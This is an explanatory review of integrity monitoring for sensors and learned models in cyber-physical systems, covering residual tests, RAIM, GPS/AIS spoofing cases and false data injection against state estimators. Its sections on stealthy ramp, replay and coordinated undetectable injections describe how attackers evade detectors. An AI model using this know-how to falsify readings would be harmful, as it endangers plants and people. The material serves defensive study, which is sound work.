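# Integrity monitoring for sensor data and machine learning models in safety-critical cyber-physical systems

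## What does integrity mean for a sensor reading and for a learned model?

Integrity monitoring means checking a running system's measurements, and increasingly its machine learning models, for signs of corruption. It matters most in cyber-physical systems, such as cars, airliners, power grids and water plants, where software reads sensors and acts on a physical process. The software has little information about that process beyond its sensor readings, so if the gauge on a full tank reads half full, the software leaves the inlet valve open.

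Much of the vocabulary of integrity monitoring comes from aviation. Satellite navigation is nearly always accurate, but a pilot descending through cloud needs a warning when it is not. *Recent Advances in Sensor Integrity Monitoring Methods* (Costa de Oliveira, Sill Torres and García-Ortiz, 2022) reviews the techniques that grew out of this need and finds that work on other kinds of sensor remains scarce and scattered.

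### The control loop

Operational technology means the computers, controllers and networks that run physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

A water tank shows every part of the loop. The process is the water, which flows in through a valve and out through a pump. A sensor measures the level once a second. A network carries the reading to a computer, which forms a state estimate, its best calculation of the true level from the measurements it has. With a single good gauge, the estimate may be just the latest reading, while a navigation system has to combine many measurements to get one position. The controller compares the estimate with the set point, the level the operators want, and sends a command to an actuator, which here is the valve or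 pump. The actuator carries out the command, the level changes, and the sensor measures it again.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, experimented on such a tank in a room-sized water treatment plant. Its set point is really a band, from a low mark at 0.5 m to a high mark at 0.8 m, where the controller closes the inlet. The tank overflows at 1.1 m. One line of physics predicts the next level from the present one:

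next level = present level + (inflow − outflow) ÷ base area

with the flows in cubic metres per second. Some round numbers, chosen here for easy arithmetic, make this concrete. If the base measures 2 square metres and the inlet delivers 2 litres a second with the pump off, the level climbs 1 mm every second, and the water takes five minutes to get from the high mark to the brim.

Urbina and colleagues also identify where an attacker can compromise the control loop. A compromised sensor reports a false level. A compromised actuator does not carry out the controller's commands, and a compromised controller issues commands that its own rules would not produce from the readings it received.

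### Where a learned model can sit

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules an engineer wrote. It can be used in four places in the control loop.

A learned model can interpret camera images or lidar returns (distances measured with reflected laser light), for example to detect a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. In a tank system, it might read the level from a picture of a sight glass. Between the sensor and the controller, it can estimate a quantity that no instrument measures, such as the outflow of a tank that has no flow meter, which engineers call virtual sensing. It can also replace the controller and choose the valve command itself. Or it can run alongside the control loop as an anomaly detector, which learns or is given a description of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the system departs from it.

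The harm a learned model's error causes depends on the model's role in the system. An error in a perception model reaches the controller looking like any other measurement, even though every physical sensor is healthy. An error in a learned controller directly moves an actuator, such as a valve. An anomaly detector's failure to raise alarms has no visible effect until an anomaly occurs.

In industrial plants, the documented uses of learned models are mostly monitoring and advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, places predictive models at every level from field devices to site-wide supervision. Plants use them to look for early signs of equipment trouble, forecast maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Some modern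 controllers also run small pre-trained models locally to detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state. CISA places large language models in the business network and judges that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. It also advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

### Integrity, and what it does not guarantee

Integrity has different meanings in security and aviation. The NIST glossary entry *integrity* defines it as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which the European Space Agency (ESA) quotes, concerns trust in the correctness of the information a system supplies, and includes the system's ability to warn its user in time. If a level gauge crusted with mineral deposits sends wrong readings over a well-protected network, the readings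 meet the security definition but not the aviation one.

A system that moves water or cars needs integrity in both its sensor readings and its learned models. A reading has integrity when it matches what a healthy, undisturbed sensor would report at that moment, within the sensor's normal error. A model has integrity when its code, settings and weights (the numbers that training produced) are the ones its developers tested and approved, and when nobody corrupted the training.

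A valid cryptographic signature on a sensor reading shows which device sent it and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the reading is accurate. *Sensor Data Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hristozov, Matson and colleagues, 2022) points out that most sensors do not authenticate their data, and that an attacker can disturb the measured value itself without touching the sensor, for example with electromagnetic interference or sound waves. A sensor that signs its readings would still put a valid signature on the false value.

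The gap between integrity and correctness is wider for models. A water-depth reading can be compared with the actual depth, but a model is compared with its approved version, which may itself be poor. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs, though nobody had tampered with it. The report also concludes that learned perception "will never be perfect" and that learned controllers can become unstable. An integrity check on a model's files would not detect any of these problems.

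Integrity is also easy to confuse with accuracy, availability and confidentiality. Accuracy is how close measurements usually come to the truth. ESA treats accuracy as a global characteristic of a system, and integrity as a real-time criterion for deciding whether to use it. Availability is the share of time during which usable data arrives. Strict integrity checks tend to lower it, because a system that rejects readings more readily also stops more often. Confidentiality concerns who may see the data. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) lists it beside integrity and availability as a pillar of information security. An eavesdropper who copies the tank's readings breaches confidentiality without making the readings any less true.

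A Safety Integrity Level, or an Automotive Safety Integrity Level in cars, classifies safety requirements and functions under particular engineering standards. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) stress in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* that this classification is separate from whether a computer's picture of a physical system is still valid.

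### Faults, attacks and drift

A fault is an unintended error and an attack is a deliberate one. Ma, Dang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four cases in *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies*: healthy operation, a fault in the process, a benign sensor fault and an attack. If the tank springs a leak, the process has failed and the gauge correctly shows a falling level. If the gauge sticks, the process is still working but the reading is wrong. An attacker can produce the same wrong reading on purpose, which makes sensor faults and attacks hard to tell apart.

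The response depends on the cause. A leak needs a repair crew, while a falsified channel needs to be isolated and investigated. In simulations of a chemical plant and a wind farm, Ma and colleagues could often separate process faults from corrupted measurements. Their method scored 0.873 and 0.895 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. They then copied the readings from 36 simulated attacks in each simulation and labelled the copies as accidental sensor faults. The score for distinguishing attacks from faults was 0.500, as expected with identical inputs. When a fault and an attack produce the same readings, only outside evidence such as maintenance records or security logs can distinguish them.

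Drift is a gradual, benign change in the process or its surroundings that makes a model, or a detector's record of normal behaviour, out of date. (Engineers also say that a gauge "drifts" when it slowly loses its calibration, but that is a sensor fault.) For example, if the town downstream grows and draws more water each year, a detector trained on the old pattern starts to raise alarms, even though every reading is true and the model is unaltered. CISA lists drift among the main risks of AI in plants and names changes to production processes as one cause.

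Drift is one form of what the National Academies call distribution shift, a mismatch between training data and the data a model receives in use. This mismatch can exist from the first day of use, because the training data may have gaps or come from simulations that differ from the real world. Training may also have sacrificed accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones, and the model may then be used where those rare cases are common.

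### Residuals, thresholds and the two ways to be wrong

Most detectors compare what a sensor reports with what a model or the other sensors predict. The difference is called the residual. If the level in the tank was 0.600 m a second ago and is rising at 1 mm a second, the predicted level is 0.601 m. If the sensor reports 0.621 m, the residual is 20 mm. The detector raises an alarm when the size of the residual reaches a threshold.

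Healthy sensors are noisy, so the threshold can't be zero. Costa de Oliveira and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which the designer fixes an acceptable probability of a false alarm, meaning an alarm when nothing is wrong. The probability of a missed detection, meaning a fault that triggers no alarm, follows from that choice.

The tank shows how steep the trade-off between false alarms and missed errors can be. Assume that healthy residuals are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 mm. A threshold of 6 mm then raises a false alarm on only 0.27% of healthy readings, but at 86,400 readings a day that is about 230 false alarms. A threshold of 10 mm reduces them to roughly one every three weeks, but it misses a sudden 6 mm gauge error about 98% of the time, compared with half the time for the tighter threshold. There is only one chance to catch the error, because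 the next prediction starts from the false reading.

For this reason, Urbina and colleagues prefer to state the expected time between false alarms instead of a rate. An operator can judge whether one false alarm an hour is tolerable, but to interpret a rate of 0.1% they need to know how often the detector makes a decision and how rare attacks are. If attacks are very rare, almost all alarms can be false even when the detector's error rate is low. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead them into further mistakes.

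The third quantity is time to detection, the interval between the start of the problem and the alarm. Averaging residuals over a longer window suppresses chance outliers but usually delays the alarm. In the tank example, the alarm must come within five minutes of the water passing the high mark, so a six-minute delay is too long.

### Why an opponent changes the problem

A stuck gauge does not choose its error to suit the detector. An attacker can.

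Suppose an attacker who controls the gauge's signal makes it climb at half the true rate, starting from the low mark. Each second, the predicted rise is 1 mm and the reported rise is 0.5 mm, so the residual is 0.5 mm, a quarter of the ordinary scatter. This is unlikely to trigger either threshold above. After ten minutes the gauge reads 0.8 m and the controller shuts the inlet, but the water is actually at 1.1 m. Urbina and colleagues tried attacks like this on their real tank, and one of the three they plot spilled water. Tests that add up small residuals over time greatly reduce, but don't eliminate, the error an attacker can introduce undetected.

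They therefore assume an adversary who knows the physical model, the statistical test and the threshold. Such an adversary adapts to every change in the detector to avoid being caught, so the detection rate, the standard score for a fault detector, is zero by definition at any threshold and useless for comparison. Detectors can instead be judged by how far an undetected attacker can push the level per unit of time, weighed against how often they raise false alarms. A tighter threshold still helps because it forces the false readings closer to physically plausible values, which slows the damage.

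Backup equipment has a similar limitation. NIST notes that the supervisory systems for pipelines and power grids usually have significant redundancy, but that this may not be enough to counter a malicious attack. Redundancy helps with chance faults because two gauges rarely fail in the same way at the same time, but one attacker may be able to falsify both.

### How aviation puts numbers on integrity

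Aviation uses testable requirements to decide whether a position estimate can be trusted. The table lists the terms used in these requirements, with the values that Costa de Oliveira and colleagues report for LPV-200, a demanding standard for satellite-guided landing approaches.

| Term | Meaning | LPV-200 value |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest error the operation can tolerate without a warning | 40 m horizontal, 35 m vertical |
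| Time to alert | The longest allowed delay between a fault and the warning | 6.2 seconds |
| Protection level | A bound on the present error, which the receiver calculates as it flies | No fixed value; it must stay below the alert limit |
| Integrity risk | The probability of a dangerous error that nobody is warned about | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |

The receiver cannot determine its true error, so it calculates a protection level from its measurements and from assumptions about how they go wrong. ESA's *Aircraft integrity* (2020) illustrates this with a circle around the aircraft that contains every position it might be in, inside a wider circle that marks the alert limit. When the inner circle reaches the outer one, the system raises an alarm, even if the calculated position is accurate.

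Integrity risk covers the dangerous remainder, in which the error exceeds the alert limit while the test statistic stays under its threshold:

P(error > alert limit and test statistic < threshold) ≤ permitted risk

The same standard requires a vertical accuracy of 4 m 95% of the time, so one position in twenty may be off by more than 4 m. Its integrity requirement allows an error beyond 35 m to go without a warning only once in five million approaches.

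The terms apply to the tank with little change. The alert limit is 0.3 m, the distance from the high mark to the brim, and the time to alert must leave operators enough time to close a valve. The probabilities are harder to transfer, because a protection level is only as good as the error model behind it. Costa de Oliveira and colleagues describe how the usual bell-curve assumptions can fail in cities, where signals bounce off buildings and produce errors outside the calculated bound. Attacks are even harder to model, because nobody can assign a failure rate to a person who chooses when to strike.

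Even without an attacker, learned models lack a trustworthy error model of this sort. The National Academies point out that the data is in effect the specification of a learned component, and that no data set can cover every combination of camera image and lidar scan. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist only for narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. Testing can estimate how often a perception model errs under the conditions the testers included, but it is much harder to establish a bound of two in ten million that holds in fog on a road absent from the model's training data.

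## How are sensor readings falsified, and what has happened outside the laboratory?

To measure the water level in a tank, a sensing element responds to the water's pressure, electronics turn the pressure into a number, a network carries the number to the controller, and a database usually keeps a copy. An attacker can introduce a false value at any of these stages. Cryptographic authentication protects the network well, but it protects the other stages only partly or not at all.

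### Where a false value can enter

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Satellite navigation is an easy target because civilian GPS signals are typically neither encrypted nor authenticated (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*). A nearby transmitter can broadcast a stronger counterfeit signal, and the receiver then calculates its position from that. Jamming only drowns out the genuine signals, so the receiver loses its position instead of reporting a wrong one. False light can spoof cameras and lidar in a similar way.

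Authentication can protect a physical signal only if the signal carries data, so it cannot protect something like the water pressure at the bottom of a tank. A satellite can sign its broadcasts so that receivers reject forged ones, although an attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay may still shift the calculated position.

A reading starts as a small voltage inside the sensor, and interference can change that voltage. Someone with access to the device can also alter its calibration or software. In both cases, the sensor would sign a number that is already wrong.

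Authentication works best against tampering on the network. The sensor attaches a short code to each message, calculated from the message and a secret key, and the controller repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If someone without the key changes the reading, the codes no longer match. An old message still carries a valid code, so each message also needs a counter or timestamp to show that it is new. Authentication also can't ensure that messages arrive, and when they go missing, digital controllers often keep using the last value they received.

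An attacker who can write to the controller's memory can replace a reading after the controller has checked its code, and may also be able to send normal-looking numbers to the operators' screens. The useful protection is to authenticate people and programs with passwords, write protection and limits on which computers may connect. This fails if the attacker takes over an authorised engineer's computer.

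Plants also store their readings in a database called a historian. Engineers use this history to investigate accidents and train anomaly detectors, so an attacker who alters it can hide past events or cause a detector trained on it to classify abnormal behaviour as normal. Signing each record and linking it to the one before reveals later changes and deletions, but not readings that were already wrong when they were stored.

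### The standard attack model

Whatever the route, the controller ends up with a wrong number, so researchers describe falsified readings with one equation:

reported value = true value + injected error

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, write it for a whole system at time step k:

ỹₖ = yₖ + Γbₖ

Here yₖ contains the measurements the sensors made, ỹₖ the measurements the controller receives, and bₖ the errors the attacker adds. Γ is a matrix of zeros and ones that shows which channels the attacker can reach. For example, an attacker who controls a tank's level gauge but not its flow meter can falsify only the level reading. An equation of the same form covers falsified commands to pumps and valves.

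The simplest injected error is a constant bias. In the example tank, a bias of −0.3 m makes water at the brim (1.1 m) read as 0.8 m. If this bias starts all at once, it produces a residual of about 300 mm, but only for one reading.

A slow ramp avoids that initial jump by growing a little at each step. The gauge that climbed at half the true rate had a ramp of −0.5 mm per second added to its reading, so its error reached the same −0.3 m after ten minutes.

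In a replay attack, the attacker records readings during normal operation and later substitutes them for the current ones. The injected error is the difference between the recorded and current readings, which the attacker never has to calculate. The recording includes realistic sensor noise, which is one reason detecting a replay takes special methods.

A stealthy attack keeps the detector's alarm behaviour looking normal. Teixeira and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires the residual to stay below the alarm threshold at every step. The difference matters for a detector that usually raises 230 false alarms a day, because a day with none would look suspicious. Under either definition, stealth depends on the detector as well as the attack, so the same ramp attack can evade one detector and trigger another.

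False data injection is the general term for changing measurements so that the system estimates a wrong physical state. An attacker who falsifies readings from several sensors may be able to choose errors that agree with one another, so that comparing the sensors does not expose them.

### What an attacker needs

Teixeira and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system, which data the attacker can read, and which data or equipment the attacker can alter. The table applies this classification to the main attacks they discuss.

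| Attack | Knowledge of the system | Data the attacker reads | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Some channels | Nothing |
| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks messages |
| Replay | None for recording and playback | The channels to replay | The same channels |
| Bias injection | How the control loop and detector settle after a constant error | None | Some sensor readings, commands or both |
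| Zero-dynamics | An exact model of the physical process | None | All commands |
| Covert | An exact model of the process, controller and detector | All channels | All channels |

A zero-dynamics attack exploits processes whose internal state can change while the measured outputs stay the same. The attacker sends commands that cause such a change, so the sensor readings can be accurate and still show nothing wrong.

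Teixeira and colleagues tried four of these attacks on a laboratory rig of four connected water tanks, which a remote computer controlled over a wireless network. In the replay attack, they played back old readings from one sensor while they emptied a tank, and continued until the levels had recovered. This did not trigger an alarm. Because they replayed only one sensor's readings, they had to understand the plumbing well enough to take water where the other sensor would not register the loss.

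The bias attack gradually added errors to one sensor reading and one pump command. A tank overflowed about two and a half minutes later, again with no alarm. The zero-dynamics attack emptied a tank in about 25 seconds. It triggered an alarm only after the tank was empty and a pump had reached its limit, at which point the attack no longer matched the system's physics. Blocking 90% of the sensor messages raised no alarm, though the tanks were holding steady at the time and their levels hardly changed.

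These are single demonstrations against one detector, with an alarm threshold chosen for illustration, so they don't show how often such attacks would succeed against a carefully tuned system. They do show that keeping the plant's design secret is a weak defence, because replay requires almost no knowledge of the design and the bias attack requires much less than a complete model.

### Industrial plants: Stuxnet and the 2026 controller attacks

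Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of replay against an industrial plant. Teixeira and colleagues, citing the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), report that it could record and manipulate data in a plant's control network. They count replay combined with physical disruption as one of its modes of operation, and infer from its complexity that its developers knew both the process and the control system well. They are more cautious about its effects, writing that it "supposedly" infected and disrupted an industrial control system. Analysis of the software can establish that its developers built in a replay function, but it is weaker evidence of what operators saw on their screens during the attack.

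Teixeira and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers pumped water out of a working irrigation system while falsifying its water-level measurements to hide the withdrawal.

It is unclear whether the intruders in more recent attacks on plants falsified anything or only gained access. In August 2026, five US agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that read a plant's sensors and drive its pumps and valves. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) lists manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings as the sectors the attackers target most.

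The attackers look for controllers exposed to the internet and exploit default or barely configured passwords. Their tools are AI-generated scripts that pass for legitimate monitoring software. The agencies judge that AI has greatly reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools.

The advisory reports no falsified sensor readings, but it documents scripts that can read and write a controller's memory, configuration and control program. The attackers have read and written data blocks, the areas of memory where the program keeps its values. The agencies assess this as reconnaissance, testing and preparation for later disruption. The access could be enough to falsify a reading, since a data block may hold a tank level, but the controller might soon overwrite the false value with a fresh measurement.

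The agencies advise operators to detect intrusions using records of who connected and what they changed. Operators are told to look for connections from computers that engineers don't normally use, and for writes to controller memory outside maintenance periods. These records can reveal an intruder who has not yet altered any readings.

*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the advisory does not identify the attackers. It also reports that two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported separate intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian hackers. Those attackers also targeted controllers, and the article does not describe any falsified readings in either case.

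### False positions at sea

The evidence for falsified readings is much stronger in shipping, because large ships must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which continually broadcasts the position that the ship's GPS receiver calculates. If the receiver accepts a counterfeit signal, anyone who collects AIS messages can see the false position.

Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They used a residual test, in which a filter predicts each ship's next position assuming constant speed and heading, and flags reported positions more than 5 km from the prediction. It also flags speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. The researchers count an episode only when at least 70% of the reports in a half-hour window fail these checks.

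They then compared ships, because a broken transponder affects a single ship while a regional counterfeit signal affects many receivers at once. This step left 31 zones where several ships had shown related false movements. The researchers consider the evidence of spoofing strong in 22 of these zones and suggestive in the other 9. Of the 22, they found outside corroboration for 13, and nobody had reported the remaining 9 before.

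Several checks support the method. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, the method never flagged more than 1% of vessels. The affected ships in a typical zone sailed under about 30 different flags, which makes a coordinated deception by their owners unlikely. The method still detected all 31 zones when the researchers varied the 5 km threshold between 2 and 10 km.

The grades for individual zones deserve more caution. For the Strait of Hormuz, the corroboration is earlier Iranian interference and the disruption more than a year later, which are evidence about the region rather than the particular episodes in the data. Near the Canary Islands, one of the newly reported zones, 7 ships counted as affected in the peak month under the strict criteria and 403 under the loose ones.

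The study also can't detect a slow ramp. It misses displacements under 5 km, episodes shorter than half an hour and attacks on a single ship, so Raymaker and colleagues call their result a lower bound on spoofing worldwide. AIS data doesn't show where a spoofing transmitter is or who operates it.

The best-known case is the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground near the Eliza Shoals off Jeddah on 10 May 2025. The ship had been broadcasting false positions, including one some 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Raymaker and colleagues found that the ship's false track followed the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, as the false tracks of other ships in the area in January 2025. The fifth decimal place corresponds to about one metre, so the match is more likely to come from a single source of interference that had been operating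 for months than from coincidence.

The cause of the grounding is less certain. According to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, the ship-tracking companies Windward and Pole Star Global concluded that someone had probably spoofed the ship, but its operator, MSC, had not confirmed this. Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia*, which Raymaker and colleagues cite for the incident, describes the cause as under investigation. The tracking companies and researchers who attribute the grounding to spoofing worked from the positions the ship broadcast. A casualty investigation would also have to establish what the crew saw on the bridge and whether they steered by it.

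A faulty receiver can put a ship in similar danger without an attacker. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* describes how the *Rosco Poplar*'s GPS malfunctioned near Bond Reef. The resulting grounding alert was so odd that the vessel traffic operator dismissed it as an error, and the crew received no timely warning.

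Some ship operators falsify their own ships' positions. The tanker *Hyperion*, which several governments sanctioned for carrying Russian oil, broadcast false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels probably did something similar. In these cases, the GPS receiver works correctly but the AIS message gives a false position. Signing the messages would do little to stop this, because the operator would control the equipment that signs them.

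### Cargo theft on US roads

In October 2026, news outlets linked GPS spoofing to a series of thefts from American trucks. *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), published by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, excerpts an Ars Technica article about an NBC News investigation. Industry leaders, consultants and investigators told NBC that thieves had taken more than $100 million of data centre equipment since June.

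Most of the reported scheme is account fraud. The thieves break into freight brokers' accounts, post fake shipments, and send malicious links to the trucking companies that respond. They then use those companies' accounts to bid for real loads. Spoofing appears only once, in one of the largest thefts, where false tracking coordinates kept the owners from following the cargo. The $100 million is therefore the total for all the thefts, not for spoofing alone.

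The account also doesn't describe how the thieves falsified the coordinates. They could have broadcast a counterfeit signal to the tracker, tampered with the tracker itself, or changed the coordinates in an online account they had already taken over. Authenticated satellite signals would help only against the counterfeit broadcast.

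## How do redundant measurements expose a false one?

A controller that has several measurements of the same process can check whether they could all be true at once. The simplest arrangement is three gauges on one tank. If two read 0.6 m and the third reads 0.9 m, the third is probably wrong. Few plants can afford three of every sensor, but physical laws also allow a controller to check different meters against one another. For example, the water that flows into a pipe junction must also flow out, so the meters on the incoming and outgoing pipes should agree.

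### The least-squares test

Suppose two pipes, carrying 10 and 6 litres a second, join into a third that carries 16. Each pipe has a meter whose random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 litres a second. The meters give three measurements of two unknowns, because the flows in the first two pipes determine the flow in the third.

Engineers write such a system as

z = Hx + e

where z contains the m measurements, x the n unknown quantities (the state) and e the meters' errors. The matrix H converts a state into the readings that perfect meters would give. For the pipes, the equation stands for three lines:

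z₁ = x₁ + e₁
z₂ = x₂ + e₂
z₃ = x₁ + x₂ + e₃

The consistency test starts by estimating the state. It picks the flows that make the squared residuals as small as possible in total, after dividing each by the variance of its meter's error so that precise meters count for more. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix of the values 1/σᵢ², and σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter i. The test then adds up the weighted squared residuals that remain:

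J = Σ (zᵢ − (Hx̂)ᵢ)² ÷ σᵢ²

If the meters are healthy and their errors are independent and normally distributed, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. With one spare measurement, as here, J exceeds 6.63 1% of the time, so a designer who accepts a 1% false alarm rate sets the threshold at that value.

Now suppose the first meter reads 11 while the others correctly read 6 and 16. The measured inflow exceeds the outflow by 1 litre a second. Because the meters are equally precise, least squares spreads this discrepancy evenly and estimates flows of 10.67, 5.67 and 16.33. Each residual is one third of a litre a second, so

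J = 3 × (1/3)² ÷ 0.1² = 1/0.03 ≈ 33

This is far above the threshold, and the test raises an alarm.

The alarm does not show which meter is faulty, because all three residuals have the same size. Any one of three faults would fully explain the readings: meter 1 reads 1 too high, meter 2 reads 1 too high, or meter 3 reads 1 too low.

The test also often misses small errors. An alarm requires an imbalance of about 0.45 litres a second, so an error of 0.4 litres a second in one meter triggers it on only about 39% of readings.

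With a second meter on each inlet pipe, for five in total, the controller can identify which meter is wrong. It leaves out each meter in turn, and the remaining four agree only when it leaves out the false one. Placement matters because if only the first inlet pipe had a second meter, the controller couldn't distinguish an error in the second pipe's meter from an error in the outlet meter.

### Five satellites to detect, six to exclude

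Satellite navigation receivers run the same kind of test, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). It is autonomous because the receiver can run it without outside help, provided it tracks more satellites than it needs to calculate a position.

A receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance. The receiver must therefore solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. The equations are nonlinear, but near an approximate position they are close to the linear form z = Hx + e.

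With four satellites, the receiver can find a position and clock error that fit the measurements exactly, even if one measurement is false. All the residuals are then zero, so they can't reveal the error. A fifth satellite provides one spare measurement, so a large error in any one of the five leaves a nonzero residual.

A receiver needs at least six satellites to identify and exclude one with a false measurement. It leaves out each satellite in turn and tests whether the remaining five measurements agree. Only the group without the false measurement should pass. With five satellites, each test would use only four measurements, which always agree. More than six may be needed if the satellites are bunched together in the sky, because their measurements are then a poor check on one another. Receivers typically have 7 to 12 satellites in view, and a barometric altimeter can take the place of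 one satellite.

RAIM also supplies a protection level, the bound on position error that the receiver compares with the alert limit. For each satellite, the receiver works out the largest signal error that the test could miss and how far that error would shift the calculated position. The protection level is the largest of these shifts plus an allowance for ordinary noise.

In the pipe example, the test misses a faulty meter only once in a thousand readings when the error is about 0.98 litres a second. An error of that size in meter 1 moves the estimate of the first flow by two thirds as much, or 0.65. Errors in the other two meters move it less, so the protection level for this flow is about 0.65 plus an allowance for noise. The test gives enough protection if the plant can tolerate an error of 1 litre a second, but if the plant can tolerate only 0.5, the test is inadequate even when every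 meter is working correctly.

For aircraft, the horizontal alert limit is typically 2 nautical miles en route, 1 near the airport and 0.3 (about 560 m) on the final approach. A protection level calculated in this way depends on where the satellites are and how noisy their signals are expected to be, but not on the current residuals. Pilots can therefore check before take-off whether RAIM will be available along the route.

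Civil aviation's RAIM generally assumes that only one satellite is faulty at a time, and an attacker can break that assumption.

### False readings that agree with one another

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that coordinated errors can completely defeat the least-squares test. A control centre uses hundreds of power measurements to estimate the voltage angles at the grid's buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Operators rely on this estimate to prepare for equipment failures.

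Suppose an attacker adds a set of errors a to the measurements, and that a = Hc for some change c in the state. The injected errors are then exactly the changes that healthy meters would show if the state really had moved by c. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

The residual is the same as before the attack. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the test raises the same alarms it would raise without the attack.

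In the pipe example, adding 1 to the readings of both the first and third meters has this effect. This change matches a real increase of 1 litre a second in the first pipe.

| Situation | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | J | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All meters correct | 10 | 6 | 16 | 0 | No |
| Meter 1 reads 1 too high | 11 | 6 | 16 | 33 | Yes |
| Meters 1 and 3 both read 1 too high | 11 | 6 | 17 | 0 | No |

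Liu and colleagues simulated such attacks on five standard test grids, the largest with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. An attacker free to choose the weakest spot needed only 4 meters to corrupt the estimate in these grids. In the largest grid, 10 meters were usually enough to put a chosen error into a specific voltage angle. Attackers who could not choose their meters did much worse. With a random 30% of the meters, they could construct an undetectable attack about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid, but only 10% of the time in the 118-bus grid.

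These results use a linear approximation of power flow, which is nonlinear in real grids, so an injection calculated this way would leave some residual, especially if the injection is large. The attacker also needs to know H, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Liu and colleagues note that power companies usually keep this information secret, but that a commercial mapping product already covered every power plant and major substation in North America.

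### Which meters to protect

One defense is to secure some of the meters so that an attacker can't change their readings. An injection can then go undetected only if the false state it produces is consistent with the protected meters' unchanged readings. If those meters alone determine the whole state, no false state is consistent with them.

Protecting enough meters to prevent such attacks is expensive. Liu and colleagues proved that in a system with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always find an undetectable injection. The defender therefore has to protect at least n meters, which is two of the three pipe meters, or about 300 of the 1,122 meters in the largest test grid. The choice of meters also matters, because a thousand protected meters in the north of a country provide little information about the south.

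If an alarm sounds, operators can rely on the protected meters alone. Small errors can still escape detection. With meters 2 and 3 protected, an attacker who adds 0.4 to meter 1 escapes the test on about 61% of readings and moves the estimate of the first flow by 0.27 litres a second. If the attacker repeats the error, tests that combine readings over time have more chances to detect it.

### How many false sensors an estimator can tolerate

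The second approach is to recover the true state even when some sensors give false readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when this is possible. They assume an attacker can add errors of any size to up to q unknown sensors, and they leave out ordinary measurement noise.

For measurements at a single moment, an estimator can correct any q false sensors only if every possible change in the state would alter the readings of more than 2q sensors. In the pipe example, flows of 10 and 6 would give readings of 10, 6 and 16, while flows of 11 and 6 would give 11, 6 and 17, so the two states differ in only two readings. If the controller receives 11, 6 and 16, a single false meter could explain the readings under either state, and the controller cannot tell from them which state is correct.

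The five-meter arrangement meets the condition for q = 1 because any change in the flows alters at least three readings. The same reasoning explains the number of satellites needed. If the satellites are well placed, a change in position or clock error leaves at most three measured distances unchanged. It therefore alters at least two of five distances, which is enough to detect one false signal, and at least three of six, which is enough to correct it.

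*Linear system security* (2017) defines a system's security index as the smallest number of sensors an attacker must falsify to stay undetected. Falsifying half that number, rounded up, is enough to make it impossible to recover the true state with certainty. In its example, a system has seven sensors and an index of five, so an attacker must falsify five sensors to escape detection but only three to prevent reliable recovery of the true state.

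An estimator cannot correct false readings from half or more of the sensors, however long it collects data. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that, for almost all linear systems, an estimator can correct false readings from any number of sensors below half if it uses enough successive measurements. With seven sensors, it can correct up to three.

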